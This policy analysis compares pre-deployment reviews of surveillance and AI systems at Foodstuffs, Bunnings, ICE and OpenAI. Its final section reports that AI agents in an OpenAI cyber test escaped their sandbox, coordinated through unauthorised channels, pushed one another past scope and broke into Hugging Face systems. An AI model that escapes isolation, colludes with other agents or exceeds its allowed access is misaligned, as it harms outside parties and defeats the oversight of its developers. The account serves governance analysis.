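Before Foodstuffs began its face recognition trial in New Zealand, Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster asked the company for evidence that the technology was a justified way to reduce retail crime, as Scoop's *Privacy Commissioner To Keep A Close Eye On Foodstuffs North Island* (2024) reports. Foodstuffs wrote an impact assessment and hired Scarlatti, an analytics firm, as independent evaluator. When Webster opened his inquiry in April 2024, his test was whether the cameras made a practical and statistically significant difference to crime compared with less intrusive options, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs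 North Island's FRT trial starts today*.

The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The cameras scanned faces 225,972,004 times, including repeat scans of the same people, and the system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. It raised one alert for roughly every 130,000 scans.

Foodstuffs has changed some of the constraints since then. The table lists the rules in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) and, where the documents make it clear, the source of each rule.

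| Constraint in August 2026 | Known origin |
|---|---|
| The match threshold is 93%, up from 90%. | Scarlatti and the Commissioner recommended an increase. The Commissioner suggested 92.5%. |
| The system deletes a face that matches nobody within 60 seconds. | The Commissioner recommended immediate deletion. |
| The system deletes a face that triggers an alert at midnight the same day. | Not stated |
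| Two trained employees must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. | Not stated, though the Commissioner considers human checks essential. |
| Two employees must also check each new watchlist entry, and may not add anyone under 18 or with a disability. | Not stated |
| An offender stays on the watchlist for up to two years, and an accomplice for three months. | Not stated |
| Shops do not share watchlists. | Not stated |
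| People whom staff misidentify can choose a process based on tikanga, or Māori custom. | Not stated, though Foodstuffs consulted two Māori data consultants. |

Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports the recommendation to delete faces immediately and links the higher threshold to two harmful misidentifications. Foodstuffs does not attribute any constraint to its lawyers or security staff. Its general counsel, Julian Benefield, publicly defended the trial, but this reveals little about what he asked for in private.

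The rule for requesting removal from the watchlist may work badly for the people who need it most, those whom staff added by mistake. They must email Foodstuffs with the date and time of the incident and an account of what happened, but they may know none of this. They can first ask the shop what information it holds about them, but they would have reason to ask only if they suspected they were on the list.

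### How often staff approached the wrong person

The count of mistakes rose as more people examined the records. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff worked out who a customer was only after speaking to them. Scarlatti later counted nine people whom staff had wrongly approached, including two they asked to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* attributes all nine to human error in the checking process. One shopper, from Rotorua, took a claim to the human rights tribunal, according to RNZ's *Privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* (2025).

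The Commissioner's inquiry found up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the two-person check or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. Another 104 records were unclear. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen adds the two figures to get 117 potential failures.

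Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts, or roughly 870 times. The error rate for these approaches would be 1% if staff made nine mistakes and 13% if they made 117. The higher figure is almost certainly too high, because in 73 of the unclear cases the notes do not show whether staff approached anyone, but the lower figure depends on the same poor notes. Foodstuffs also claimed to have been right "over 98% of the time". That cannot be the software's accuracy, since staff confirmed only 69% of its alerts.

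Some errors began with the watchlist. The Commissioner said Foodstuffs should have checked it for low-quality images before the trial, and named this omission as one of four causes of a serious misidentification. Rite Aid had made the same mistake. Foodstuffs missed the problem even though, according to Sagen, it had consulted people for 15 months before the trial.

The trial could not show whether the system misidentified some ethnic groups more often than others. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) explains that the Commissioner could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people because the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. Shops had no records of the ethnicity of the people they misidentified. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* criticised the company for continuing to use the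 cameras without evidence about this possible bias.

### Did the cameras reduce harm?

Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assault and abuse, by 16%, or about 100 incidents (four per shop). Scarlatti attributed around half of the reduction to staff who approached repeat offenders, and the rest to offenders who stayed away. Foodstuffs North Island first announced that the trial had prevented 130 incidents, but later put the number at 115, or one for every two million scans. Its latest figures, which run to July 2026, show a 13% reduction and 369 incidents avoided.

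These estimates depend on what would have happened without the cameras. Scarlatti planned to compare the 25 shops with others that had no face recognition, but the comparison shops lost interest and reported less. The evaluator then compared how results changed over time, still without random assignment. A shop that stops reporting incidents looks safer than it is, so the missing reports alone could have made the cameras look less effective. But if shops joined the trial after an unusually bad period, some of their improvement might have happened anyway.

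The evaluation also did not fully answer the Commissioner's opening question, because it did not compare the cameras with alternatives such as an extra guard at each entrance. Foodstuffs North Island argues that guards forget faces, change shifts and leave their jobs, which is plausible. But most customers in the company's own survey preferred more security staff in principle, even though they broadly supported the cameras.

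Sagen also points out that Foodstuffs paid Scarlatti, and that the Commissioner judged a trial he had proposed. She concludes that the trial failed and that continued use is unlawful. The evidence supports a weaker criticism, that the cameras probably reduced harm somewhat but nobody knows whether a less intrusive measure would have done as well. The evaluator also thought face recognition had most likely increased wrongful approaches, because staff approached more people overall.

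In June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned every visitor, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He also advised "a degree of caution" about the results. His finding covered only the trial, and Foodstuffs had to make further improvements before it could use the system permanently or in more shops. According to Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the Commissioner told other retailers that the finding was "not a green light".

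Foodstuffs kept using the cameras in the 25 shops under the same rules after the trial ended in September 2024, nine months before the Commissioner published his findings. It now plans to review its impact assessment every year and whenever it changes how it uses the system.

### Bunnings: the regulator and the tribunal disagree

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, reviewed its first system far less thoroughly. Pointon Partners' *To Scan or Not to Scan* (2026) describes how Bunnings tried face recognition in one store and then used it in 62 between 2018 and 2021. The system compared customers with a database of people whom Bunnings linked to theft, violence or fraud, and staff checked any match. The system deleted faces that did not match after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

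According to Dowdle's *Facial Recognition And Privacy Law In Australia*, Bunnings' preparations amounted to legal advice, a manager's presentation to senior management, and training for six employees. The company did not write a privacy impact assessment or mention face recognition in its privacy policy. It later argued that mentioning it would have warned criminals.

In November 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings, finding that even a face scan lasting milliseconds counted as collecting sensitive information, for which the chain generally needed customers' consent. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* recounts that customers had not consented and that signs in stores were unclear and sometimes missing. The Commissioner accepted that the technology might reduce violence and theft, but thought scanning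 thousands of people for this purpose was disproportionate.

Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own. On 4 February 2026, the tribunal found that Bunnings had not needed consent, because staff and customers faced threats serious enough for an exception in the law to apply. The tribunal and the Commissioner assessed the same cameras, deletion times and human checks, but disagreed about how much danger justifies scanning everyone who comes in.

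The tribunal and the regulator, the OAIC, agreed that Bunnings had prepared badly. The tribunal said the company's steps "amounted to random enquiries and actions", according to the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026). In its statement on the ruling, the OAIC noted that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment that considered privacy. The tribunal also upheld the finding that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scans. Legal advice alone was therefore not an adequate review, even though the tribunal later accepted Bunnings' main legal argument. Bunnings should have weighed the danger against the intrusion in writing before it started scanning. Instead, the tribunal did this about five years after the scanning stopped.

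Bunnings has since expanded its use of the technology. In New Zealand it started with two stores in April 2026, after considering the findings on Foodstuffs, and reached all its stores there by July. It plans to start in South Australia in February 2027 and extend the system to most of its Australian stores during the year. The OAIC told Information Age that it had no part in "endorsing or approving" these plans (*Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia*, 2026). It urged other retailers to treat the ruling as a case study.

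Bunnings' Australian plan resembles the Foodstuffs system in several ways. Both chains use the same supplier, Vix Vizion, and two members of Bunnings' retail crime team must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Bunnings says the system will delete unmatched faces in under two seconds and faces that trigger an alert after 72 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Bunnings picks Vix Vizion for Australian facial recognition rollout*.

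But Bunnings will keep one watchlist for each state or territory, whereas each Foodstuffs shop has its own. A wider list can help staff identify someone who has been violent in one store and then goes to another. It also makes mistakes more serious, because if staff in one store wrongly add someone, that person could trigger alerts in every participating store in the state. The benefit is also limited, because repeat offenders accounted for only 28% of threatening or violent incidents at Bunnings over five years, and staff cannot use a watchlist to identify someone who has never caused trouble before.

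## A US immigration app used before its assessment was finished

Years after Bunnings first scanned customers' faces, a tribunal told the company it should have written a risk assessment beforehand. A White House memorandum already requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy AI that could seriously affect people's rights. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, gave its officers a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. Eight months later, ICE was still working on the assessment.

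### What federal agencies must do first

The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but he kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can qualify even if a person makes the final decision, so an app that only suggests a name may be high-impact even though an officer makes the arrest.

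Some uses count as high-impact unless the agency decides otherwise, including biometric identification by law enforcement, such as face or fingerprint matching, and software that picks one person out of many in a public place. An official who decides that such a use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and that officer can reverse the decision.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment compares the system's expected benefit with that of existing methods, describes the data, and covers costs, the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and when the agency will reassess the system. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also train operators, monitor the system in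 use, arrange suitable human oversight and collect feedback. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

Each large agency needs an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, legal advice, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, a mix much like that of the hospital's board. But these boards coordinate and govern AI in general, and the memo does not require them to approve each system. It leaves officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to decide whether to accept the risk, preferably those responsible for the results of the programme that uses the AI. Such officials know the work and can act quickly, but they may have the most to gain from accepting the risk.

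The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, because the job includes both promoting AI and ensuring it follows the rules. The officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer may not delegate this power, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow.

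Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that the safeguards were in place, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet them. The memo is less clear about systems launched between its publication and the deadline. It requires an assessment "before deploying" high-impact AI, which suggests that the year's grace was meant for systems already running, though an agency could read it as covering everything. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible.

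The memo creates no rights for the public. Someone whom an app misidentified would therefore probably have to rely on other laws in court.

### From the border to the street

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed Mobile Fortify and shares it with ICE, another agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025), an officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera and search the government's largest biometric database.

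ICE says the app became operational on 20 May 2025, according to DHS AI Explorer, a website that reproduces the department's list of its AI uses. The public learned of the app about a month later, from leaked emails. In one, ICE told officers to use it "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

According to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, the matching system ordinarily photographs people entering or leaving the United States. A traveller at a border crossing usually stands still and carries a passport that an official can check. On a street at night, the person may be moving, the light may be poor, and the officer may have no document to compare with the result. tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian news report based on the Guardian's, quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who warned that ICE was using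 the technology in the conditions that produce the most wrong matches.

Under M-25-21, a change in context counts as a significant modification if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Good test results from airports would therefore have provided only weak support for using the same software on the street.

### A privacy review by the agencies that wanted the app

When DHS plans a system that collects personal data, its staff first write a privacy threshold analysis. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* explains that this document determines whether the system needs a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice of the records it will hold. The privacy impact assessment is an older requirement, based on a 2002 law, and is separate from the AI impact assessment in M-25-21.

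The tracking project dates Mobile Fortify's threshold analysis to February 2025. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that, according to the analysis, ICE does not let people decline a scan and keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Fingerprints and photographs that match nobody are also kept for 15 years. Foodstuffs, by comparison, deletes a shopper's facial data within a minute if the face matches nobody on the watchlist.

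In November 2025, a coalition led by EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, urged the department's chief privacy officer to stop ICE from using the app in the field. In the letter, EPIC argued that ICE had failed to carry out a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although the threshold analysis indicated that the app required one. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP, the two agencies that wanted to use the app, had made the determination.

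To avoid duplicate paperwork, an agency could reasonably rely on its earlier privacy assessments of the databases the app searches, provided the new use resembles the old one. But an assessment written for border crossings is unlikely to have considered an officer scanning a passer-by who has no right to refuse. In Biometric Update's view, the threshold analysis was enough to let the agencies move quickly but would not survive sustained scrutiny by Congress or the courts.

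The timing was also odd for the version ICE prepared for local police who help with immigration enforcement. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes the threshold analysis for this tool, the ICE Task Force Module, which is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. The analysis lists a launch date of 24 September 2025, but ICE's privacy office approved the analysis a day later. Either the review came after the launch, or the launch was delayed and nobody corrected the date. The analysis describes the project as still in development, which supports the second explanation. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could eventually receive the tool.

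### The earlier limits on face recognition

The department had once reviewed face recognition more centrally. In September 2023 it issued Directive 026-11 and promised to review all its existing uses of the technology and test them for unintended bias. It also put its chief privacy officer and its civil rights chief on a new AI policy working group with technology, purchasing and policy officials, according to HS Today's *CIO Hysen Named First DHS Chief AI Officer as New Policies Released*.

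The directive prohibited indiscriminate or wide-scale surveillance with face recognition and did not allow a match to be the sole basis for civil enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* describes a public report, required by the directive, that reviewed the performance of eight priority uses. The reviewers used the department's own tests, operational statistics and outside test results, and compared demographic groups where they could.

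The department took the directive off its website in February 2025, about three weeks after President Trump's inauguration. That alone doesn't prove it had cancelled the rule. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, records that Wired reviewed a year later show that the department approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling centralised privacy reviews and removing its department-wide limits on face recognition. These changes may help explain why the two agencies' privacy officers had so much say over the app.

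One important limit on the department's use of AI remained in force. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the department's under secretary for management signed Directive 139-08, a general policy on AI. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists its prohibitions, which include using AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. An officer who detained someone based only on a Mobile Fortify match would therefore still have violated department policy.

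ICE's own description of the app made this rule harder to follow. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. In testimony 404 Media obtained, a CBP official said the app returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman. Officers who believe a result is definitive have little reason to look for other evidence or trust a document that contradicts it.

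### The department's defence

In October 2025 the department told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP had confirmed that its agents were using the app. According to tportal, the department said in early 2026 that Mobile Fortify does not violate constitutional rights or compromise privacy, uses a high matching threshold, and searches only limited immigration databases. It added that no court had blocked or restricted the app and that officers used it lawfully across the country.

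A high threshold and a limited search would both reduce wrong matches, but neither is enough to show how many would remain. The number of faces each scan searches matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every 100 million comparisons. A search of 200 million photographs would produce about two wrong matches on average, while a search of one million would produce about one in every hundred searches.

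Published figures for that number differ. 404 Media put the app's database at about 200 million photographs, while Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. These figures may measure different things, since a scan doesn't necessarily search every photograph in a database.

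Wired reported that officers had used the app in the field about 100,000 times by February 2026, and that the app could not reliably verify who people were, contrary to the department's descriptions. Completed tests under field conditions would have helped to settle the dispute, but ICE had not finished its testing, according to department records published in late January.

### The January 2026 inventory

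Federal agencies publish a list of their AI uses each year. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the list DHS posted in late January 2026, which included more than 200 active uses. Both ICE and CBP classed the Mobile Fortify app as high-impact, so they accepted that OMB's safeguards applied to it.

ICE reported that it was still working on the impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts. It had not finished its plans for monitoring harm to security, privacy or civil liberties. It had no fail-safe to limit serious harm and no process for appealing a result. Eight months after deployment, it listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress".

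ICE did report one completed approval, an authorisation to operate, which is the government's security clearance for an information system. M-25-21 keeps this clearance separate from the decision to accept the risks of AI. The app had therefore passed its security check while the work on people's rights was unfinished, and a system that is well protected from hackers can still give an officer the wrong name.

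In its entry, ICE explained that it did not own the AI models and had not trained, tested or evaluated them. CBP ran them with technology from the company NEC, and ICE officers only saw the results. But under M-25-21, an agency that can't examine a model must still test it by other means, such as submitting queries and checking the answers. ICE could have asked volunteers to stand on a dark street and counted how often the app named them correctly. Even good tests by CBP would not have shown how ICE officers reacted to a doubtful match.

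ICE would have struggled to defend the app as a pilot. The agency listed it as deployed, people could not opt out, and 100,000 uses do not look like a limited trial. Democratic congressional staff described the app as still in beta testing when officers began using it in the field, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*.

The safeguards did not apply to some other ICE tools because the department had classified them as not high-impact. The department listed 51 active uses as high-impact. Officials had decided that another 46 were not, although the OMB presumes that they are. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers find leads. The department reasoned that ELITE outputs only address data and is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.

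Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes how officers used an app called Elite, apparently the same tool, as a map of people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean as little as a past contact with immigration authorities, and it could apply to people who had since become citizens. According to sworn testimony in Oregon, the app's leads were generally not accurate. The court record indicates that ICE used the app to find areas where many people with an "immigration nexus" lived. The address data may not have decided any single arrest, but it appears to have influenced where officers went to make arrests.

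In February 2026, the judge in that case issued a preliminary injunction. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to show that ICE had made unlawful warrantless arrests, because officers had not properly assessed whether people would escape before the officers could get a warrant. He did not rule on whether ICE had completed its AI assessments.

### At and after the April deadline

In January 2026, before the deadline, Illinois and Chicago sued the department. They argued that Mobile Fortify exceeded the powers Congress had granted to collect biometric data, and gave examples of agents who had scanned US citizens without consent. The same month, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, introduced a bill that would ban the app except at official border crossings and require the destruction of data it had collected from citizens. Biometric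 Update expected Republicans to oppose the bill and doubted that it would get out of committee.

The department published an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. If a safeguard was still missing on 3 April, the agency should have stopped using the system, but an entry completed in July doesn't show whether the agency did so.

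FedScoop's account of the update does not mention Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE finished the app's assessment on time, finished it late, or kept using the app without finishing it.

Changes to other entries show how an agency can make its records compliant without completing an assessment. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to pilot status, although the department had earlier described it as operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the information about safeguards, all of which it had marked as in progress. CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact and deleted its description of the safeguards. The department also downgraded a visa database with face recognition, but it gave a reason, saying that officers used the tool only as an advanced search function.

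ICE also retired two high-impact tools. Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to try to disappear while their cases were pending. The other tool, in use only since January, screened job applicants' CVs. ICE may have retired them because of the safeguards, but it may equally have done so because they were of little use.

Another entry casts doubt on whether the inventory accurately records which tools are in use. In January, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July it said it had started using the tool in June 2025.

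### A power to waive the department's own bans

A revised version of Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026. It kept the ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits, and clarified that translation and transcription do not count as such reliance. It also left a ban on improper large-scale surveillance almost unchanged, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

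But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including these bans. MeriTalk reports that the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances, and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The military waiver for autonomous weapons doesn't require written reasons, but it is for cases of urgent need, which this waiver apparently does not require.

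Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that waivers would not expire, that the privacy and civil rights offices would not independently review them, and that the department would not have to notify Congress or the public about them. He said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the legal conditions would help much, because a competent chief AI officer could always write a justification.

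The condition about government-wide policy has some effect, because M-25-21 is such a policy. For example, to excuse Mobile Fortify from an impact assessment, the chief AI officer would still have to report the waiver to the OMB and recertify it every year. But M-25-21 does not ban large-scale surveillance or arrests based solely on AI, so the OMB's reporting rules would not appear to apply if the officer waived only the department's own bans. The directive also covers national security systems, which M-25-21 excludes.

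The revision also changed the ordinary rules. The January 2025 version required human oversight of AI that affected rights or safety, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for high-impact AI. Deciding that a tool is not high-impact, as happened with ELITE, can therefore also remove the directive's requirement for human oversight. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

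The surveillance ban may soon matter in practice. In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud before it happens. ICE said its chief information officer's staff would check any AI used under the contract against the revised directive. If they found a conflict with the ban, ICE could change how it used the service, or the chief AI officer could waive the ban without telling the public.

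## OpenAI: an internal group advises and executives decide

OpenAI requires an assessment before it releases its most capable models. Its best-known failure of 2026 happened at an earlier stage, in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into another company. Tests of this kind supply the evidence for its assessments.

### A joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI once shared review with Microsoft, its main investor, through a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to examine new models for major risks before their public release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model before the board reviewed them. The board's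 members had the standing to object, but they could examine only what the companies brought to them.

OpenAI published its own process in December 2023 in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. On 15 April 2025 it replaced that document with the *Preparedness Framework*, which still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026.

### What the framework covers

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Other company policies cover smaller harms. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI research that speeds up AI development. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it thought the risk did not fit the definition and needed society-wide solutions.

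For each ability OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity they are as follows.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | It automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. | Strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
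| Critical | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI treats a misaligned model, which acts against its developers' intentions, separately from a malicious user because the safeguards differ. For example, checking customers' identities does not stop a model that causes harm by itself.

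### From test results to a recommendation

The process applies to every frontier model (OpenAI's term for its most advanced models) that the company plans to release, and to agents that are a large step forward in ability, even if only employees will use them. The framework's main trigger for a new review of an existing model is a change in its deployment conditions so large that the earlier reports no longer reasonably fit.

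Staff first run automated tests using the model's most powerful settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker would look for a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders.

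The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. If there is too little evidence to decide, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as attacks on the model by human experts or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

When a model needs safeguards, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.

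Suppose OpenAI wants to sell a coding agent that has reached High in cybersecurity. Staff could argue that the agent refuses to help with attacks, that monitors will catch users who get past the refusals, or that only vetted customers will have access. To show that the agent will not cause harm on its own, they could argue that a person must approve its actions or that it works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no route to outside systems. Many of these safeguards are the same kind of constraint that the hospital's board wrote for its security tool. The group has to judge whether the evidence for each safeguard is good enough.

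OpenAI does not specify how good the safeguards must be, only that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of judgment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical assessment of the 2025 text, found it clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified", partly because the sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance. A number would be hard to justify for events that have never happened, but without one, two careful members of the group could read the same report and disagree, with nothing in the text to show who was right.

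OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. This is partly reasonable, since one company's safeguards achieve less when people can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, as some members of Axon's ethics board feared would happen with armed drones.

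### Who advises and who decides

In April 2025 OpenAI described the Safety Advisory Group as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says that reappointments give continuity and new members bring fresh views. One-year terms also let executives drop a member they find inconvenient by letting the term expire.

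The group's conclusions go to the same executives, who decide whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group. According to the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by delaying. It is therefore a purely advisory internal board, and its members depend on the people they advise.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the executives. It can review their decisions and require reports from them, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand or to review it within a set time, so a reversal could come after customers had started using the model. OpenAI could then switch off access, but it could not undo an attack already carried out.

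Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, and can report suspected violations of the framework. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision, though it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn whether the executives rejected it.

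### Where lawyers and ethics advisers come in

The Preparedness Framework doesn't reserve a seat on the Safety Advisory Group for a lawyer or an ethics adviser, but it doesn't list the members' departments either, so a lawyer may well sit on the group. The group can ask independent experts for an opinion, and the framework gives expertise in biological risk as its example. In December 2025 OpenAI also planned to seek outside security advice through a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as a way to bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with its teams.

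A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives lawyers clearer duties. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the general counsel is among those who may propose them. Legal and compliance reviews check that the people who manage risk are following the framework. After an incident, staff must work out whether any law requires a report to the authorities. None of these steps requires a legal opinion on each model before release, whereas US military lawyers must give one on each weapon.

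The law has nevertheless widened what OpenAI must consider. The governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, which overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no levels for it, and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release.

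The governance framework also has more definite rules on re-review. OpenAI must record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Under the EU rules, it must update its report on a model if further training changes the model's abilities, if new connections to OpenAI's systems materially raise the risk, or if a serious incident undermines the earlier reasoning. It must also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

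Neither framework gives an ethics adviser a role, although OpenAI employed a chief of ethics, Chloe Bakalar. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that she had recently left. The same report claimed that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) treats the matter as disputed. Both accounts are compatible with a reorganisation that spread the specialists across teams under one manager. Such a change would matter to the Safety Advisory Group because its members depend on these specialists' reports.

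### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research prototype that it never intended to release. Staff switched off the safeguards in customers' versions so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in this test, from one another.

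The isolation failed, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and searched other companies' services for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report says they downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

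In its written reasoning, at least one agent called the use of Hugging Face's systems "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its intended scope. Another agent paused over running unauthorised code until a third posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. No person had to approve the step. An instruction to stay within scope did little once agents began to take their goals from each other.

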